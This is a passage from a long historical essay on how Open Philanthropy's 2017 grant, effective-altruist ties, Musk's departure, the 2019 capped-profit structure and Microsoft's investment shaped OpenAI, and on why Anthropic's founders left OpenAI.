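Hoffman also had an answer to this. If the grant was large by OpenAI's standards, then Open Philanthropy had substantially scaled up an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous. Either the grant was small and gave OpenAI a cheap endorsement, or it was large and contributed to the race. The second half of the argument depends on his view of OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy did not share. But endorsement and acceleration were both possible harms that the funder needed to consider.

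### From the movement to the laboratory

Money was only one of the links between effective altruism and OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano were already working there when Open Philanthropy made its grant, and their presence helps explain it. Open Philanthropy hoped that others would follow, and expected the grant to improve career options for leading thinkers who wanted to do AI research focused on safety.

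By then the movement had its own programmes for guiding careers, including university groups, conferences and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which jobs do the most good. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which people named the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder behind the survey was supporting. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and the Effective Altruism Global conferences at 12%. These figures suggest that the programmes influenced people's careers, but not that they decided them, since respondents also gave answers such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". The figures also don't show how many of these people went to OpenAI.

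Effective altruists disagreed about whether anybody should work at such a laboratory. An 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky covered whether it is good to take a job at an AI company that you think is particularly careful. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan says that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. This advice does little to resolve the disagreement, because people who think OpenAI makes AI safer and people who think it speeds up a dangerous race can both follow it. One defender of the 2017 grant, writing in an online discussion, guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. He still thought their presence was probably good on balance, and that their labour had mattered much more than the $30 million. That comparison is sensible, because an organisation can replace a donor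 more easily than it can replace a very good researcher.

The movement also had links to OpenAI's board. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that OpenAI's filing for 2020 lists eight directors, including Karnofsky and Tasha McCauley. Helen Toner, who joined on 8 September 2021, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, which is good evidence of a connection with the movement. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* says only that McCauley has "ties" to effective altruism, which is too vague to show what the connection was. Toner and McCauley both voted to remove Altman in 2023.

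Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021, more than a year after the three-year grant was due to end. He was married to Daniela Amodei, who was helping her brother start Anthropic, and he cited a potential conflict of interest. The published terms of the grant gave a seat to Karnofsky personally and mentioned no right for Open Philanthropy to choose his successor, so any influence it still had on the board after he left depended on the other directors and their views.

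### Did the bet pay off?

One of the questions Open Philanthropy set itself for judging the partnership was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading research groups. It was, and a few years later it was the best-known AI company in the world. This supports Open Philanthropy's forecast, but it supports the case for the grant only if Karnofsky's presence changed what OpenAI did. If it didn't, Open Philanthropy had helped fund a powerful laboratory without being able to influence it.

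It is much harder to say whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later said in an online discussion that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that it is difficult to establish what any one director changes. Another participant recalled hearing an Open Philanthropy researcher say that the seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This may be true, but it is second-hand and outsiders can't check it. Karnofsky had one of eight board votes in 2020, so he could achieve little without persuading other directors.

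Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how well its views still matched those of OpenAI's leaders. In 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement. Later events suggest that their views diverged, though they don't show who was right. Dario Amodei left to co-found a competitor, Christiano left to set up his own research organisation, and in 2023 a former Open Philanthropy employee was one of the directors who tried to remove the chief executive.

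Karnofsky defended the grant in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He added that the grant was a separate question from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in early decisions. He said this had brought benefits but did not name a decision that had gone differently because he was there.

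His comparison with a hypothetical replacement is also reassuring only if a more careless company would probably have taken OpenAI's position. Without OpenAI, there might instead have been no company in that position for several more years, and he gave no argument that this was much less likely.

Moskovitz addressed the narrower question of what would have happened to OpenAI without the $30 million. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%", since it was more than a year old when the grant came. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised money from investors before 2019. The other possibility he saw was that the original donors might have given more. He hoped that the grant had, if anything, slowed AI down.

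Others in the discussion were not convinced. One compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive result. A laboratory with more money can make more draws before it has to impress investors. With these invented odds, a laboratory that spends $105 million has about a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough, and one that spends $135 million has about 74%. On this model, the grant could have made a difference even though OpenAI already existed. Moskovitz replied that start-ups don't need one spectacular result, because investors will still back a company with smaller successes at a lower price. If so, OpenAI would have carried on without the grant, but on worse terms.

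Moskovitz also recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join, rather than selling a seat to close a deal, and would not have minded a refusal. This account weakens the accusation that OpenAI was desperate for the money. It also raises the question of whether Karnofsky could have had the seat for much less than $30 million.

No one can know for certain what would have happened without the 2017 grant, and several of the missing facts would be hard to recover even with full access to both organisations' files. Board minutes might show what Karnofsky argued for, but not what the other members would have decided without him. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2018 might not know whether Open Philanthropy's approval had affected their decision. If OpenAI's actions had even a modest effect on the chance of a catastrophe, a tiny change in those actions, for better or worse, would outweigh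 the $30 million. The grant's defenders and critics can therefore both reach large conclusions from small assumptions about its influence, which neither can measure.

### Effective altruist money and the field of AI safety

Open Philanthropy's money had a clearer effect on the small field of AI safety than on OpenAI. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was already uneasy about providing so much of some other grantees' budgets. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Effective altruists dominate AI safety, though they make up only a small part of global health and animal welfare work. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the magazine had no obvious motive to exaggerate the field's insularity.

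A dominant funder can shape which questions researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network do) "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Others in the field blame the habit of working mainly with friends. The AI researcher David Krueger reported that colleagues outside universities told him they didn't publish through academic channels partly because they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

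Some of this has an innocent explanation. Most academics dismissed the subject for years and US federal agencies had little interest in funding it, so the people who took it seriously turned to the few donors who did too, and they got to know one another. Without effective altruist money, the field might have been more varied or might hardly have existed.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes this community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It recruits through web forums and career advice, and produces knowledge through forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who reads Bostrom, joins a student group, takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the community's forums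 in the evenings. Because members work across industry, universities and policy organisations, the community's ideas reach people who have never heard of it.

The study describes how beliefs spread, but doesn't show that they are false. Physicists also learn from one another and train their own successors. The important question is whether outsiders can check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses Ahmed's work to warn about reliance on trust and reputation, and about the political influence of a small group. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and document how they tested their claims. Such rules would help reduce groupthink in published research, but would not have applied to Karnofsky's conversations in OpenAI's boardroom.

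The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are much more hostile. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and beliefs, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist. They say that AGI's builders centralise power and evade accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, where safety protocols are possible.

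Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom examine. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to determine much of the future. Brennan objects, however, that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether people give AI priority depends on whether they expect that it might kill everyone within thirty years, whatever their philosophy.

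Brennan is right that the ancestry of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, and it does little to explain the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy argued that AI might progress quickly and that a few laboratories were important, which someone with no interest in posthuman futures could accept. The complaint about accountability is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. OpenAI gained a prominent donor that the public associated with caution and a director who shared some of the public's worries, but the public had no way of finding out what he did about them.

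## How OpenAI placed a company under its charity, 2017 to 2019

Within four months of Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need far more money than donors were likely to give. They spent the next year and a half working out what kind of company could raise it and who would control that company.

### The cost of computing power

In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that big computer clusters mattered less than good ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, according to an update in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The system OpenAI was training to play the video game Dota 2 improved as it got more processors. Sutskever explained that a large cluster had previously let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single big one, so a university could keep pace with Google. Now researchers could combine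 hundreds of chips to run one experiment a hundred times larger in the same time. The smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

In July, OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, and he guessed that Google Brain, Google's main AI group besides DeepMind, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, which OpenAI could afford. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought that building AGI might take just under $10 billion of hardware, more than seventy times what the nonprofit ever raised.

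Technology companies had supplied OpenAI with cheap computing, but in August 2017 Microsoft refused to provide it for the Dota project. A Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter", according to court documents reported by GeekWire. OpenAI bought the computing from Google instead, although its founders had set it up as a counterweight to Google.

The founders disagreed about how much they could raise from donors. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman also reported that "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, was annoyed by talk of a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a charity, and he mentioned $100 million. The report is second-hand and there was no firm offer, but it suggests that effective altruist money might have been available to keep OpenAI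 a charity. That money would not have lasted long, since Brockman estimated in November that OpenAI would need up to $150 million for 2018 alone.

### Musk's terms

Musk told Brockman in July 2017 that a nonprofit had been the right structure at first but might not be anymore. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a research charity until the end of the year, become a for-profit developer of AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unknown later date. When OpenAI's system beat leading professionals at one-on-one Dota in August, Musk said it was time for the next step.

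Musk's lawyers later quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives fuller notes of the call, in which he asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something", and added that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

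Musk wanted more than half of the new company's equity, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four of its first seven directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. However, under his proposed rules a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority.

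Brockman and Sutskever had already told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, that they needed an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. On 20 September 2017 they emailed Musk that his plan gave him a path to such control. He said he did not want it, but he also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create. Altman later testified that Musk had spoken of perhaps passing control to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman was by then defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but the email shows that the worry about control predated it.

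In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever also asked whether AGI was truly Altman's primary motivation and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions and kept them from challenging Musk sooner, and they offered to give up their equity. But Brockman's private notes from that month, quoted by Fortune (2026), include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He worried that Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He seems to have cared about who controlled AGI and about getting rich.

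Musk ended the talks nine minutes after the email arrived. He said he would give no more money until the others committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

A central issue in Musk's lawsuit, which he lost in 2026, was what the others then led him to believe. In November 2017 Brockman noted that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a company with a social purpose. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI argues that this was a reason for refusing the commitment Musk wanted, and that they never gave it. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified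 to the same effect. Fortune, however, says that he and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI's reading fits the sentence about lying, but it fits less well with Brockman's prediction, in the same notes, that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". They may have avoided an explicit promise while letting Musk think that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

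### Tesla and Musk's departure

Musk next proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company. By OpenAI's account, he offered a budget of a billion dollars immediately and exponential growth after that. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired from OpenAI for Tesla, explained the reasoning in January 2018. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and Google's parent company could easily pay for this out of its profits. If OpenAI couldn't keep up but kept publishing, it might only help Google for free. Building a product from scratch would distract it from research, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. Karpathy thought Tesla's car sales could pay for the work instead.

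This would have solved the money problem by giving OpenAI to a company with ordinary shareholders. In September, when Musk seemed likely to buy a chip company through Tesla, Brockman and Sutskever had objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla either. For a few weeks the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public. OpenAI maintains that Musk supported the idea at first, but the safety team had concerns, and by the end of January he had rejected it as a threat to OpenAI's credibility.

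Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. This was true, but OpenAI did not mention the struggle over control or his belief that it was on "a path of certain failure" against Google. By his own estimate he had supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash, so his departure made a donation-funded laboratory even harder to sustain. In December he told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The people he later sued largely agreed with him about how much money OpenAI needed.

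### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Altman had sent a draft to Musk, who replied that it sounded fine.

In the Charter, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. That is a more modest aim than Altman's in 2015, when he proposed to create the first general AI. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, as Sutskever had privately predicted two years earlier.

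The Charter said that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, but humanity can't sue, and the Charter gave nobody a new right to sue on its behalf. OpenAI added that it expected to need substantial resources and would act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and other stakeholders. A week before Altman sent Musk the draft, Zilis reported that Altman was already designing an investment for four or five large corporations, with returns limited to 50 times what they put in.

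The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. Details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise addressed the worry that one more laboratory would make the race more dangerous, but OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was. OpenAI also said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The better it succeeded at staying there, the less often the promise would apply. OpenAI's newer guiding principles omit the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

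### How the capped-profit company worked

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The charity ran the business as general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners, who contributed money or work in return for a share of the profits. Most of OpenAI's roughly 100 staff now worked for the partnership.

The charity's board controlled both organisations. Since a charity has no shareholders, the directors chose new directors themselves. Investors had no vote on how management ran the company (Fortune, 2025). The board had eight members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for OpenAI, and five outsiders, including Karnofsky, McCauley and Reid Hoffman. Only a minority of directors, so at most three, could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Those who did could not vote when the interests of the limited partners might conflict with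 the mission, such as on payouts. This rule was relevant from the start because Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors.

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Altman told Musk that the investors understood they "should never expect a profit". In 2022, he wrote that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

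OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. The first group could receive at most 100 times their investment, so somebody who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later groups. Anything above the limit belonged to the charity.

To see when the limit takes effect, suppose the $10 million bought a right to 1% of everything the partnership paid out, which would value the partnership at $1 billion. The 1% and the valuation are invented for the example.

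| Total paid out | 1% of the total | Investor keeps | Charity gets from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

An investor who puts in an amount *I* for a share *s* of total payouts *D* receives *sD* or 100*I*, whichever is smaller. The cap applies only when *D* exceeds 100*I*/*s*, which is 100 times the valuation at which the investor bought in. Most investors would be very happy with a tenfold return, but the charity would get none of it.

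Early criticism came from Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit*, which called the caps "extremely modest". Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, quote a later article that said the cap was so high it "might as well not exist". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues in 2019 that she was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

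OpenAI's answer was that AGI would be worth far more than the company could ever owe its investors. This sounded fanciful in 2019 but less so now. When OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, its implied valuation was $500 billion, according to GeekWire, or 500 times the valuation in the example. Even if later share issues had cut the investor's stake to a quarter of its original size, it would have been worth 125 times the original $10 million, and the cap would have given a fifth of that to the charity.

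OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was also meant to remove an incentive the company might otherwise have to seize ever more value and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Once investors reach the cap, they have no reason to gamble for more, but until then they have the same incentives as any other investors. If rushing out a risky model would raise their return from 10 times their money to 20, a 100-fold cap gives them no reason to wait.

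### Microsoft's first billion

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital and would license some of its technology rather than build its own product, which would mean "changing our focus".

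Microsoft was afraid of falling behind. In a June 2019 email, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models and was "multiple years behind the competition" in large-scale machine learning (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied approvingly. Bill Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI.

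The deal gave Microsoft no control over the charity's board. Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that Microsoft was entitled to a board seat but had not taken it, and according to GeekWire it still had no seat in 2023. Brockman also said that OpenAI could license its technology but did not have to, and would refuse if licensing conflicted with the mission. But GeekWire describes a commercial licence as part of what Microsoft received for its investment. Under the terms that applied until 2025, Microsoft would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

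Microsoft got a veto that neither company mentioned when they announced the deal. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that required approval from the limited partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which implies that everyone else had contributed about $176 million. The decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft could not order OpenAI to release a model, and one of its executives testified that it had never refused an approval. But in March, OpenAI had announced that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. By July, it would have needed Microsoft's consent to do so.

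The cap also applied only to Microsoft's return on its investment, not to what it earned by selling computing to OpenAI. Hood expected Microsoft to make its money mainly from those sales, and part of the $1 billion would return to Microsoft as payment for computing.

### Funding the mission or breaking with it

Those who defend the 2019 company can point to how much AI has cost. Sutskever's guess of $10 billion was far too low. By 2026 Microsoft alone had spent more than $100 billion on its partnership with OpenAI, counting investments, infrastructure and hosting, according to testimony reported by GeekWire. No charity could plausibly have raised that much. Within six months of Microsoft's first investment, the two companies had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. The charity kept its control of the board and its claim on profits above the cap.

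Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". GeekWire reports that under cross-examination he acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced. He may not have known about all of its work, since OpenAI said in 2019 that the charity ran educational programmes and policy initiatives. Still, for years the public got little from the charity beyond any benefit from its control of the company.

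Feldman and colleagues argue that the new company significantly eroded OpenAI's nonprofit status. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). Two years later OpenAI had investors. They couldn't outvote the charity, but OpenAI would need more of their money, which gave them influence that the voting rules didn't cover.

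OpenAI's priorities soon shifted toward making money. In March 2019 it said it would concentrate "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after creating safe AGI. In 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He may only have been flattering Microsoft during negotiations, but 2022 notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, are stronger evidence of the shift. She recorded that the goal people at OpenAI cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue, and Altman had told staff that they had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment.

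The 2019 decision therefore looks like the decisive step, even though it left the charity legally in charge. Whether it was a mistake depends mostly on whether the Charter was right that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge. If it was, OpenAI needed investors, and these terms protected the charity more than joining Tesla or becoming an ordinary company would have. If OpenAI could have served its mission by studying safety and advising governments, $100 million from Karnofsky would have paid for a lot of that work. OpenAI also had some time to decide. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that it should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively.

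## Why a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and who paid for it

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. A year later he wrote a 26-page internal paper arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale, so larger models would be smarter. He then helped lead the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its first commercial product. Amodei resigned that December, and early in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, all from OpenAI.

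### What the two sides said at the time

OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on 29 December in warm terms. Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and Altman said he looked forward to working with them for years to come. Amodei had told staff that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI that benefits humanity. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first investors five months later, it called itself an AI safety and research company and did not mention OpenAI.

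The two sides had agreed not to disparage each other in public, so their polite statements in 2020 tell us little about why the group left. Those statements suggest a friendly disagreement about how much effort should go into products. The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a new book, *The AGI Chronicles*, described the split in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. 龙 summarises his article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. By this account, the group hired lawyers to negotiate what they called "the Divorce". They could recruit the OpenAI staff they wanted for a few weeks, and then had to leave the rest alone for a year. They could also take some internal research documents. At the online meeting where Amodei announced the news, OpenAI removed all seven from the call, cancelled their email accounts and remotely locked their laptops.

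### Trust, power and products

Later accounts put much more weight on distrust of Altman and Brockman. This distrust began in 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. According to Roose's sources, Brockman and Sutskever proposed auctioning rights to future AGI among governments. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, report that Brockman had in mind the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. That December he wrote to his colleagues that the plan would intensify an arms race and undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI maintains that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei's email shows at least that he took the proposal seriously and objected to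 it at the time.

When Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman accepted, but Amodei later learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. During the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future sale of OpenAI. A sale was the most likely way for OpenAI to keep its Charter's promise to help a safer rival. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei reportedly became convinced that Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied to him. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 confirms that Microsoft got a veto over mergers, but not that Altman lied about how Microsoft got it.

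Some of the quarrel was about status. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, was angry at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and felt that Altman played down his contributions. In 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board in an email that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. One colleague recalled that Dario Amodei infuriated people on other teams by ending arguments with the claim that his preferred course was morally right, on grounds of safety.

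Amodei also disliked OpenAI's commercial turn, which he saw as a betrayal of its promise to be unconstrained by financial return. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He accepted some commercial work and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. While working on GPT-3, he had argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, although some researchers preferred a more gradual approach.

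His conditions for staying give a better idea of what mattered to him than the farewell speeches do. He wanted the safety team to have a veto over product releases, though he doubted that Altman would agree to it. He also insisted on reporting to the board instead of to Altman, and refused to keep working with Brockman. Only the veto is plainly a safety measure, but someone who expects a company to build AGI has reason to treat its leadership as a safety question too. During the talks, the seven used a private Slack channel called BATNA, a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

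Both articles rely heavily on people from OpenAI and Anthropic, who dislike each other and whose companies were preparing to compete for investors. Still, the surviving emails and memos fit the general story, and neither article suggests that the group left because of money.

The founders also wanted to work with people they already trusted. In 2019 Amodei had thought of moving to DeepMind, until Kaplan suggested that they take everyone who cared about safety and start a company. Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם* reports that Brown and McCandlish had shared a flat, Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together at Stanford, and the Amodeis had managed all the others at OpenAI. In a June 2026 interview Daniela Amodei described the move as both a way out of an organisation they disagreed with and a chance to build one centred on safety and responsibility. Dario Amodei was less willing to discuss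 it that month, saying that the market and public opinion would speak louder than "any drama about why who left what" (Business Today, 2026). Altman explained the loss of safety researchers by telling The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

### The argument for one more laboratory

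In 2021 Amodei imagined Anthropic as a safety lab of about 50 people. He also predicted that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, close to Sutskever's guess four years earlier. A lab that size could do a great deal of research for much less, so the $10 billion estimate matters only if Anthropic meant to build AGI itself.

The founders wanted to build large models because they believed some dangers can't be studied in small ones. Anthropic argued in 2022 that capabilities and safety problems can emerge unpredictably as models grow. The founders' earlier work on human feedback illustrates why they wanted larger models. In 2017 Amodei, Brown, Christiano and others trained AI agents by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. This taught a simulated figure to do backflips. But Amodei wanted people to be able to discuss their values with a model, and GPT-1, OpenAI's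 first GPT model, was too limited for that.

Outside researchers could study another company's models only as far as that company let them. A safety-minded laboratory would therefore need its own frontier models, and investors or customers to pay for them. Anthropic has since said that "you can't do safety from second place". The critic Nathan Calvin included this remark in a list of complaints, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

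The founders also hoped for a "race to the top". If Anthropic showed that a safeguard worked and did not ruin its business, customers, employees and governments could demand the same from its rivals. A small company could then make much larger ones safer, provided the safeguard was cheap enough to copy or someone could require rivals to adopt it.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI began as a well-meaning rival to a company its founders distrusted, and both are open to the objection that another competitor gives everybody less time. The best evidence for this is a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. In late 2022, according to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had not yet released its own chatbot,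 so having a rival was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

OpenAI could hardly have built ChatGPT from nothing in two weeks, and it would probably have released something similar before long. But ChatGPT's success persuaded Google and others to invest heavily in language models, so releasing it even a few months earlier may have made everything that followed happen sooner too. The split may also have slowed OpenAI for a while. When Amodei announced that the seven were leaving, their colleagues wanted to know, among other things, who would train GPT-4.

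The founders' first reply to this objection was that somebody would build these systems anyway. Critics point out that Google's leaders declined to combine their computing power for one giant model even after they had seen GPT-3, and changed course only after ChatGPT. If progress was inevitable, that was also partly because of work by people like Anthropic's founders. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which four of the seven co-wrote, described in January 2020 how a model's performance improves predictably with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Its publication made it easier for others to justify spending money on larger models.

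Their other reply was that a careful laboratory with a lead can use it to make models safe before releasing them. That works only while the laboratory has a lead and is willing to give some of it up. Safety work can also make models much easier to sell, as human feedback did while making language models less harmful. Founding Anthropic was justified only if its influence on other companies' safety practices outweighs the effect of its competition on their speed, and nobody has measured either effect. Daniela Amodei has openly wondered whether Anthropic might accidentally make things worse.

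### The first $704 million

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit that funds work on long-term risks. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already among the most important donors to AI safety, but this time they were buying shares. Unlike Open Philanthropy, which could not have profited from its grant to OpenAI's charity, Anthropic's backers could make a very large profit, which is a reason to treat their opinions of the company with caution.

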